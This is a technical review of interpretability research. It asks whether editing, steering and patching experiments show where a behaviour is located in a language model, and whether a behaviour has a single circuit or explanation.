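Nearly every edit succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict, so the comparison is less damaging to tracing than it looks. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, for which the choice of layer explained much less of the variance. Tracing still never explained more than an extra 3.2%. It did best when the edit had to produce the correct answer from a noisy subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

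Editing any one of eight different layers could replace a fact, and this finding matters more for uniqueness. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model has built up at others. If so, tracing may still correctly identify which states normally carry a fact, but a successful edit doesn't confirm that it has.

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) argued in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* that an effective intervention is necessary but not sufficient to support a claim about location, since interventions elsewhere may work equally well. They tried to narrow the choice of locations by learning one multiplier for each location in a GPT-2 model, with penalties for changing many locations and for disturbing unrelated words.

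They also fitted steering vectors at the same locations several times. The vectors pointed in different directions each time, but the locations where their lengths changed most were more consistent. Locations may therefore be easier to identify than directions, at least when the researcher states a rule for choosing among interventions that work. Such a rule selects the smallest intervention, but larger ones elsewhere may still work.

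### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, constructed a case in which the evidence for a location looked very strong but turned out not to support it. They used Alpaca-7B, an older model with 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and studied its truthfulness on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

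Following inference-time intervention, an established method, they trained a probe on each head's output to distinguish truthful answers from false ones, and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The standard edit adds a fixed vector to each chosen head's output at every step of the answer. The vector points from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on truthful ones. The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so that a model can't score well by declining every question.

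As a control, Wang and Veitch applied the same kind of edit to 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the chosen heads worked far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing the random sets often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

However, the comparison was flawed because it used the same activations to choose the heads and the direction of the edit. If a head's probe is inaccurate, its estimated direction is probably noisy too, so the random heads might have failed because they were edited in the wrong direction.

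Wang and Veitch removed this disadvantage by training the best edit they could find for each location. The training raised the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones, up to a set margin. At each layer the edit had the form:

change to residual stream = (a · o) × Σ W_h b_h, summed over the chosen heads h

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is the fixed matrix through which head h writes to the residual stream. Training fits b_h, the direction to add at head h, and a, which sets the strength of the edit at each token. They confined the edit to the chosen heads by setting b_h to zero for all the others. For comparison, they trained an edit that could use every head.

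| Heads edited | Standard edit | Trained edit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 chosen by probing | Clear improvement | About as good as editing all heads |
| 16 chosen at random | Often no noticeable effect | Often as good as the 16 chosen by probing |
| 1 chosen at random | Not reported | As good as editing all heads in 5 of 24 cases |

None of the five successful single heads had an accurate probe.

Five out of 24 is about a fifth, which would mean about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads, though with so small a sample anything from about 70 to 430 is plausible. At that rate, a random set of 16 heads would contain at least one such head with probability 1 − (19/24)^16 = 0.98, so random sets would be expected to do well.

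These figures also imply that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a behaviour is located. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 heads is the true location of truthfulness, and a trained edit there always succeeds. A trained edit at a random head succeeds 5/24 of the time, so a success multiplies the odds that the head is the true location by 24/5 = 4.8. The odds rise from 1:1,023 to only about 1:213, because an edit would succeed at roughly 210 of the heads.

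### Whether a trained edit writes the behaviour in

A defender of the original claim could object that a trained edit may introduce a behaviour that the head did not previously produce. Training may make the head add a useful signal to the residual stream, regardless of what the head normally adds.

The form of the edit strengthens this objection. The vector b_h belongs to one head, but a acts on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. A "single-head" edit therefore uses 4,096 trained numbers to detect the situation and 128 to respond to it, and only the response is confined to the chosen head.

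So the trained edits don't show that random heads carry information about truthfulness. If training can produce truthful behaviour through edits almost anywhere, a successful trained edit at the 16 heads chosen by probing isn't evidence that those heads carry this information either.

The standard edit is less open to the objection because its direction comes from the head's own activity on real text. With this edit, the chosen heads did outperform the others. However, the selection favoured heads whose direction was easy to estimate. A fair test would need edits that stay within each head's normal range of activity and are equally well estimated at every head.

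The results with random heads refute the claim that truthfulness can be controlled only from the 16 chosen heads, even if the edits to the random heads wrote the behaviour in. The experiment leaves open whether the model normally represents truthfulness in the chosen heads. Those heads did keep a small advantage when Wang and Veitch measured the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers, though Wang and Veitch don't regard this as rigorous evidence.

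Wang and Veitch point out that monitoring a model's truthfulness through a few heads requires those heads to be unique or at least necessary. Otherwise, something elsewhere in the network could change the behaviour.

### Heads chosen by causal mediation

Heads chosen by a causal test can still be better places to control a model's behaviour than heads chosen by a probe or at random. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing heads in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. The three tasks were making a model refuse, making it less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear), and making it write in verse.

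For each task they wrote 50 pairs of prompts, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and collected the model's full response to each. They then ran the prose prompt while patching in one head's output from the verse prompt, and gave that head the score:

log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

The highest-scoring heads are those whose normal output on the verse prompt most increases the likelihood of a verse response. Scoring heads this way avoids part of the problem with trained edits, because the patched values come from a real run. The researchers then steered the highest-scoring heads, varying the number of heads and the steering strength. They counted a response as a success only if it showed the intended behaviour and was relevant and fluent.

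| How heads were chosen | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Patching | 0.40 |
| Probes | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
| Zeroing each head | 0.26 |

Zeroing tests necessity, and ranking heads by it was no better than chance at finding heads that could introduce the behaviour.

The advantage of patching shrank when the steering involved training. For each steering method, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made 18 comparisons with probes and random selection. When they steered by adding a difference between averages, at least one of their causal methods was significantly better in 94% of the comparisons. With trained edits, the figure was 44%. This agrees with Wang and Veitch's result. The choice of heads matters a good deal for simple edits, and training can make up for a poor choice.

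The rankings also depend on the type of simple edit. For verse in Qwen1.5-14B, heads chosen by patching did better than heads chosen by probes when the edit added a difference between averages (0.28 against 0.17). When the edit instead replaced each head's output with an average, the heads chosen by probes did better (0.45 against 0.20).

These results do not show that the chosen heads are unique. On the sycophancy task, steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time on the prompts used to build the vectors, and on some tasks steering every head at once worked as well as steering a few. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect location to matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once, but they did not test this.

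### Every subset of a neuron group

Researchers also make claims about groups of MLP neurons, partly because a short list of neurons can be a useful description of a model's computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders.

In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published an example in which Qwen3-32B answers a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

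The example shows that the group as a whole matters, but not that the model needs all 18 neurons or that no other group would have the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied these questions in smaller models, with groups of 12 neurons selected by a different method. A group of 12 has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one.

#### A group that passed the usual checks

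In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons mainly by how much zeroing them reduced the margin, the logit difference between the correct option and the incorrect one. Zeroing all 12 reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of individual neurons added up almost perfectly, and the same pattern appeared when Yavuz rephrased the questions.

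Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question. A typical activation had a magnitude of 2.53 and differed by 0.12 from its average on the other questions, so zeroing an activation changed it about 20 times as much as changing the question did.

The model therefore relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about Paris or any other answer. A random control could not have revealed this, because the chosen neurons did matter more than random ones.

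#### Scar, Simba and other chains

The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step leads to Simba, which Yavuz calls the bridge, and the second to Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the run on the full question. The answer flips if the bridge's logit becomes higher than the correct answer's.

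| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching all 12 neurons flips the answer | 10 of 11 chains | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Patching 12 random neurons flips the answer | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Size of smallest subset that flips it (median) | 4 neurons | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped chains with two separate subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

For the Lion King question itself, the smallest sufficient subset had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 chains that flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. A claim that "these 12 neurons" control the answer would be misleading in those cases.

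The group was fairly specific to its own question. When Yavuz used the same neurons on other chains, the patch typically closed only 9% to 18% of the margin, compared with more than 150% on the original chain. But patching the group with activations from a different two-step question still closed 85% to 92% of the margin, about half of the full effect. Part of the patch's effect therefore came from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

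#### Why confidence affects the count

Two separate sufficient subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They appeared in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with an original margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 chains with larger margins. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data, and the questions differ between the two groups, so the exact split deserves little weight.

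However, simple arithmetic predicts the general pattern. Suppose patching each of 12 neurons reduces the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 3.5, patching any four neurons flips the answer, so the group divides into three sufficient subsets with no neurons in common. If the margin starts at 6.5, a sufficient subset needs seven neurons, and any two such subsets share at least two. The neurons have the same effects in both cases, so whether the group looks replaceable depends on how far the model was from changing its answer.

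Addition can't explain all of the alternatives. If effects add and all push the same way, two separate subsets can each flip the answer only when the full group's effect is more than twice the margin. In Llama and Gemma, the median effect of the full group was below that threshold, at 1.89 and 1.82 times the margin, yet seven chains in each model had separate sufficient subsets. At least two of the seven in each model must have fallen short of the threshold. Either some neurons in the group counteracted the others, or the effects levelled off as Yavuz patched more neurons. Levelling off would fit Yavuz's finding that the effect of a group of neurons was generally smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

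The counts probably understate the number of alternatives, because Yavuz looked only within the 12 selected neurons and only at the last token of the prompt. However, Yavuz identified the separate subsets from logits and did not check the text the model generated for them. Yavuz also used far smaller models than Goodfire did, and did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons. Those neurons may be harder to replace, but the published demonstration doesn't establish whether they are.

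### Narrow regions and broad bands of layers

Researchers often begin steering experiments by trying the same intervention at every layer and keeping the layer where it works best. Raj (2026) did this in *How Far Can You Steer?* for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layers across the seven behaviours |
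|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 |

The best layers fall in a narrow region in each model, but the region differs between models. Raj therefore describes steering as localised. However, the ranges include only the best layer for each behaviour, so they don't show that steering fails at other layers. If steering a behaviour produced a gain of 0.20 at layer 13 and 0.19 at layers 9 and 17, only layer 13 would count towards the range.

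In Raj's comparison, the intervention was also stronger at some layers than at others. The sweep used the same coefficients at every layer, but the size of the resulting change relative to the residual stream varies with depth. Raj corrects for this in later experiments, but not when choosing the layers.

The chosen directions produced an average gain of 0.124 on new test questions, compared with almost zero for random directions, but Raj notes that this doesn't make the chosen directions unique.

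Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, ran a similar sweep in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the effect was spread across neighbouring layers. They therefore steered blocks of five layers, using 11–15 for deception and 6–10 for both sycophancy and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. They chose the width of five themselves, so it doesn't measure how far the effect extends.

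Two studies, one by Raj and one by Bajwa and Poesio, steered sycophancy in this model, and their best layers do not overlap. Raj's was somewhere in layers 12–16, while Bajwa and Poesio's block ended at layer 10. The studies used different examples and measures. Raj measured which of two answers the model preferred. Bajwa and Poesio showed the model a conversation, steered its processing of that conversation, and measured whether it then described the assistant as sycophantic. A researcher could reasonably report either region as the place to steer sycophancy, depending on which measure they had in mind.

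The choice of measure also affects whether steering appears to work. When Bajwa and Poesio let the steered model write its own replies, an automated judge's scores for the behaviour usually changed little, even where the model's descriptions of conversations had changed considerably. But at one setting for sycophancy, the judge's score jumped from about 1 to more than 9 out of 10 while the model became less likely to describe the conversation as sycophantic. The replies there were also much less coherent, so the high score may partly reflect damage to the model.

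The best layer for steering was often not the best for detection. Probes were most accurate at layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. The last two layers are about ten layers after the steering block.

### Restoring a skill and finding the fault

Researchers can also start from a failure and search for a layer where an intervention repairs it. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) did this for models that had learned simple skills separately. Each skill was a block of 20 learned input vectors that made an otherwise unchanged model perform one operation. One skill shifted a row of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another swapped neighbouring digits.

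Each skill worked well alone, but the model usually failed when the researchers put two skills in one prompt, with average accuracy of at most 7.6%. When they instead ran the model twice and passed the first result to the second skill, average accuracy was between 88% and 100%.

To look for the cause of the failure, the researchers took the model's internal state from a prompt on which the first skill still worked and copied it into the failing run at one layer. Each case was one ordered pair of skills from one training run, and they chose the source, position and layer separately for each case. In the three smaller models, copying the state raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases. In 18 of those 19, it also worked clearly better than copying a state from a prompt with the wrong first skill.

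These repairs did not share a common location. The researchers next chose a single source, position and layer for each model and measured the effect on the first digit's logit. The repair beat every control in only 7 of 39 cases, including some from a larger model. This result can't be compared directly with the earlier 19 successes because the two tests used different measures. The best settings for an individual case matched the common ones in only 4 of the 39.

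The objection that trained edits may supply the behaviour from outside also applies to the successful repairs. In 12 of the 19 repaired cases, the copied state came from a prompt whose answer determined the correct answer to the failing prompt. In one example, replacing each digit of the source prompt's answer with its complement gave the correct answer. The copied state may therefore have already contained most of the answer, leaving the repaired model little to compute.

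Removing information did not show the location any more clearly. The researchers found the parts of the state from which a probe could best read the first skill's result, and replaced them with average values while that skill ran alone. Accuracy did not change in any of 32 cases.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* accordingly treats the repairs as evidence of where an intervention can restore the right answer, and makes no claim about where the failure begins. The two places can be many layers apart. If something goes wrong at layer 5, a correct state copied in at layer 15 replaces the damaged one, and the model can answer correctly even though the earlier fault is still there.

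## Whether a behaviour has one circuit and one explanation

A full account of a behaviour identifies a circuit that leads from the prompt to the answer and explains what each part of that circuit computes. A head, a layer or a group of neurons is only part of such an account. Several circuits may fit the evidence, and so may several explanations of the same circuit.

### Where a computation is and what it computes

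In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) separate the question of where in a network a computation takes place from the question of what algorithm it carries out. Researchers can find a circuit first and then interpret its parts, or propose an algorithm first and then look for activations that behave like its variables.

Méloux and colleagues tested whether either order leads to a single answer by training a network small enough that they could list all its circuits. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. It takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

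When every possible circuit was run alone, with the rest of the network deleted, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. A labelling of a circuit was valid if it assigned each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output always matched the neuron's activation. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other order, starting with two algorithms for XOR and testing each with a method from causal abstraction, which treats an algorithm as a simplified model of the network. They patched the neurons that supposedly held a variable with values from another input, and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways in total to map them onto the network.

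As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no valid explanation. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

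### How much the explanations differ

Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In a second XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR, and four fitted perfectly. Two of the four are:

NOT(A AND B) AND (A OR B)

NOT((A AND B) OR NOT(A OR B))

These are the same rule written in two ways, and they fit the same neurons. One neuron holds "A AND B" or its negation, and another holds "A OR B" or its negation. The remaining two formulas add a redundant step. So in all four, the network computes AND and OR and then combines them. The location of "A OR B" remains open, because two different neurons each hold it and either can fill that role.

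The labellings in this network vary partly because the labels are binary, while the neurons' activations take more than two values. In one circuit, a neuron can be labelled NAND (off only when both inputs are 1) or NOR (on only when both are 0). Its activation falls in steps as the number of 1s rises, so a cut-off of −0.003 makes it a NAND gate and a cut-off of 0.321 makes it a NOR gate. Describing the neuron as counting the 1s would cover both labels.

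The criterion for counting circuits is also loose because it doesn't require them to be minimal. Adding one harmless connection to a perfect circuit therefore produces another perfect circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its final layers, again with three neurons each, contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Any circuit that carries the necessary information to those layers can continue through any of the 3,209, so the total number of circuits is the number before this narrow point multiplied by the number after it. But they enumerated circuits only in the final layers, which form another tiny network, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

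### Different circuits and different mechanisms

Two circuits are different if they contain different components or connections. Mechanisms are different if they compute the answer differently enough that some input or ablation disrupts one and leaves the other working. A single mechanism can contain very many circuits.

Suppose 100 connections each add 1 to a score, and the model answers correctly if the score reaches 10. Any 10 of these connections make a circuit that works alone, which gives about 17 trillion minimal circuits. Two chosen at random share one connection on average, so their overlap (shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit) is 1/19, or about 5%. Yet the model has only one mechanism, a sum, and all 100 connections contribute to it on every prompt. The disjoint groups of neurons that Yavuz found could be different circuits of this kind.

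Low overlap between circuits is therefore not enough to show that a model has several mechanisms. Researchers also need to test whether the circuits perform different functions, and two 2026 studies that did so reached opposite conclusions.

### Interchangeable circuits in Pythia models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main task, the model reads five random words, then a target word, then ten distracting words. The first five words then appear again, and the model must produce the target.

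They drew the words from four bands, based on how often each word occurs in the models' training data, and added a mixed control. For each model and condition they found three circuits, each from a fresh sample of words, for a total of 75. They used ACDC, an algorithm that tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 37% on average. But circuits from the same band overlapped by only 39%, so most of the variation arose even when the experimenters changed only the sample of words.

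To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared for only one band and added them to the connections common to all five conditions. If the added connections were specific to their own band, they should have raised accuracy much more on that band than on others. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on their own band. In all but the smallest model, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

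The test could have detected different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC samples from a class of interchangeable circuits. They don't rule out that the models also contain several independent pathways, because their results would fit that too.

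Calling the circuits interchangeable slightly overstates the result for the largest model. Its circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but those found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. In subject–verb agreement, the difference was reversed in four of the five models.

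### Circuits that change with the analyst's choices

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about one model, GPT-2 small. The task was the one from the name-mover experiments, choosing between "Mary" and "John" to finish a sentence.

Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst could justify from published work, including the kind of ablation, the metric and the rule for setting a circuit's size. This gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

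A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers matter most and how large the circuit is. Mahale was thinking of the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. Early layers came out as most important in 48% of cases and late layers in 44%.

Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size. When size was held fixed and left out of the statement, two combinations disagreed 27% of the time. Random circuits of equal size disagreed 38% of the time, so the discovered circuits contain some information about location.

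Mahale also tested whether these circuits might be interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as in the Pythia study, by checking whether pairs of circuits succeeded on the same prompts. Their results matched on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

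### Whether the two studies disagree

The studies used different models and tasks, and they also tested different things.

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Tasks | Copying; subject–verb agreement | Choosing the right name |
| What varied | Words in the prompts | Seven analytic choices |
| Main test | Whether accuracy carries over to other conditions | Whether circuits succeed on the same prompts |
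| Circuit accuracy | 88–96% on copying, without the smallest model | 51–95%, depending on circuit size |
| Agreement on individual prompts | 78–93% on copying, without the smallest model | 60% |

Many of Mahale's circuits hardly do the task. A third of them have only 10 connections, and at the low end accuracy is 51%, where guessing between the two names would give 50%. Two circuits that perform at chance will have a kappa near zero whatever the model's mechanism is.

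Kappa also stayed below 0.05 among the larger, more accurate circuits, but a low kappa among these circuits shows only that they fail on different prompts. They may still give the same correct answer on nearly all prompts. For example, if two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of prompts, even though kappa is 0.

The same arithmetic applies to the Pythia circuits. If circuits with average accuracies of 88% to 96% made unrelated errors, they would agree about 79% to 92% of the time. Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78% to 93%, so kappa might also have been close to zero for these circuits.

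So the two sets of results are compatible, because circuits can stay accurate under new conditions while making unrelated errors. Those errors may reveal little about the model's own mechanism. The intact models rarely fail on these tasks, so most of the circuits' errors must come from what the pruning removed.

Mahale's other result doesn't depend on kappa. Analysts who make different reasonable choices can report different locations for the same behaviour, even if the model has only one mechanism for it.

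### Circuits that share few connections

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for circuits with little in common that perform the same task of choosing a name. They penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. One pair of circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, of which they shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no unique mechanism.

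However, their results also suggest a shared core. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits they found with this method, but those 11 alone gave more than 90% accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7%. Deleting all three from the full model cut its accuracy from 100% to 31%, although deleting any one of them made almost no difference. Overlap was low because each circuit also contained hundreds of other connections, so it is little evidence of whether the circuits share the connections that matter most.

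Chen and colleagues reply that even this core can be avoided. They split the prompts by the order of the names and found accurate circuits for each half that used none of the three connections, but they found no such circuit for the full set of prompts. The core therefore looks indispensable only if one counts this as one task rather than two.

The three-connection circuit may not work the way the full model does. It passes through a late attention head, which lowers the scores of names it attends to, according to the original 2022 analysis of this task. In the small circuit, this head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably attends to all positions about equally. The wrong name appears twice in the prompt and the right name once, so the head would lower the wrong name's score more. This would often give the right answer without identifying who received the drink.

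### Many upstream circuits, one late state

As in the two-route network, patching, pushing or ablating a late state cannot distinguish between the upstream circuits that could have produced it. If 17 trillion circuits could have produced it, all of them remain candidates after any number of these experiments.

This affects one of the tests in the Pythia study. Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the answer position from a prompt in one frequency band to a prompt in another. At the best layer, every model but the smallest gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. They take this as causal evidence that the bands share a computation.

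But the best layer for patching was always the last or within two layers of it, where nearly all the information that determines the answer passes through the residual stream at that position. A patch after the last layer would also transfer answers between the copying rule and the memorised table in the small two-rule transformers, even though those rules use different components. The test in which connections found for one band also helped on the others is better evidence for a shared mechanism, because it gave a different result in the two-rule transformers.

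### Whether a coarser description is unique

One could reply that researchers are asking for too much detail, since a behaviour may have millions of possible circuits at the level of connections but only one at the level of attention heads.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the name task in five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differed only in their random seed. They patched sets of heads at the last token and counted a set as sufficient if the model then preferred the donor's answer on more than 90% of prompt pairs. In each of the five models, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads was sufficient. In the original GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set had three heads.

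The search could have found several pairs, so finding only one is evidence of uniqueness. That evidence covers only pairs of heads at one position and a threshold of 90%. At 95%, some of the models need three heads. A larger set that leaves out the successful pair might also work, and many upstream circuits could supply the two heads' inputs.

The blog post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a similar split in a toy network. Many circuits tied on sufficiency and necessity. One set of neurons scored best on two further tests, which examined the effect of everything outside the circuit. But several circuits connected those same neurons differently, and these circuits all tied.

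The Pythia results also look more stable at the level of heads than of individual connections. Copying usually relies on heads that attend to the previous token and pass information to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. In the 1-billion-parameter model, every head that Makou and colleagues classified as an induction head belonged to the core shared by all conditions, although many individual connections varied.

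Coarser tests can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all conditions gave about 12% accuracy. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from the same components, accuracy rose to about 97%. The list of components looked nearly sufficient only because the test kept connections that the algorithm had not selected.

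A coarser description does not guarantee agreement either. Mahale's 27% disagreement was only about whether early, middle or late layers matter most. At the coarsest level, a description can be unique because it excludes almost nothing. For example, "The next token depends on the final residual stream at the last position" has no competing description at the same level of detail, but it is true of every behaviour of every transformer.

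## When an intervention works by a route the model does not use

Even if only one circuit fits the evidence, it may be a route the model never uses. An experimenter who overwrites part of the internal state can create a combination of values that no ordinary run produces, and the later layers may still turn it into the expected answer. The overwritten site then controls the output, although the model doesn't use it that way. This can easily happen when the experimenter trains an intervention to give the expected answer, as with the trained edits that made random attention heads control truthfulness.

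### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

Méloux and colleagues used the causal abstraction framework to fit algorithms to their XOR networks. In this framework, a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on the two give matching outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the framework as a common foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

Suppose a network receives four symbols and must answer "yes" if the first pair and the last pair both match or both don't, and "no" otherwise. One possible algorithm checks whether the first pair match, stores the result as a variable L, and then compares L with whether the last pair match. On the receiver input AABB, both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". On the donor input CDEE, L is false. Copying the donor's L into the algorithm's run on AABB changes the answer to "no", because the last pair still match. If some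 site in the network holds L, copying that site's values from the CDEE run into the AABB run should also change the network's answer to "no".

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the patched network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

A network may store L in a direction that involves many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore introduced distributed alignment search, which learns what to swap:

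1. Multiply the donor's and receiver's states by a rotation matrix, which expresses them in new coordinates.
2. Replace the receiver's first k new coordinates with the donor's.
3. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the network run.

Training adjusts the rotation until the patched network gives the answers that the algorithm predicts, while the network's own weights stay fixed. If k is 1, the method learns a single direction v of length 1, and the patched state is:

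h_new = h_r + (v · h_d − v · h_r) v

In a small network trained on an equality task, the method found a representation that matched the algorithm's variable perfectly. But the method's training rewards any direction that produces the predicted answers, whether or not the network uses it.

### How two useless directions combine into one that works

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes a number x and sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x). It then multiplies the units by 0, 2 and 1 respectively and adds the results, so the output always equals x.

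The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, and they call it dormant. Only the third carries the signal. The table shows what happens when we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

| What is patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
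| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| First and second units together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along the diagonal works as well as patching the third unit, although patching either of the units it combines has no effect alone. The diagonal is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The donor's component along it is 5/√2 and the receiver's is 1/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The two inputs differ in the first unit, but the patch writes half of that difference into the second. The second unit then contributes 2 × 2 = 4, which raises the output from 1 to 5.

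In general, patching along v changes the output by:

(x_donor − x_receiver) × (v · a) × (v · b)

The vector a = (1, 0, 1) describes how the hidden units vary with the input, and b = (0, 2, 1) describes how they affect the output. For the third unit, the dot products of v with a and b are both 1. For the diagonal between the first two units, they are 1/√2 and 2/√2, which also multiply to 1. The test requires only that v overlap with both a and b, and the two overlaps can come from different, unrelated components of v.

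Ablating the diagonal doesn't expose the problem. When x = 1, setting the component along v to zero gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. This is the same calculation as patching from a run with x = 0, so the diagonal looks necessary as well as sufficient. Zeroing both units leaves the output at 1, which correctly shows that the network doesn't need either.

### The same effect in GPT-2

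Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". By about layer 8, the model has computed whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and later heads use this to predict the other name. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little.

They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name position among that MLP's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream after the layer. The MLP writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so its output weights have a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, in which neuron activity has no effect on the MLP's output.

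The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's average preference for the correct name, measured by the logit difference. A figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What is patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
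| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

As in the small network, patching one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than patching all of the MLP's neurons. Removing the direction's null-space component eliminated most of this effect, even though that component has no effect on its own.

Another possible explanation for the whole-MLP result is that the MLP might contain two real signals about name position that normally cancel, and patching one direction could separate them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Random weights have not learned anything about names, so finding an effective direction can't show that this MLP learned to carry the signal.

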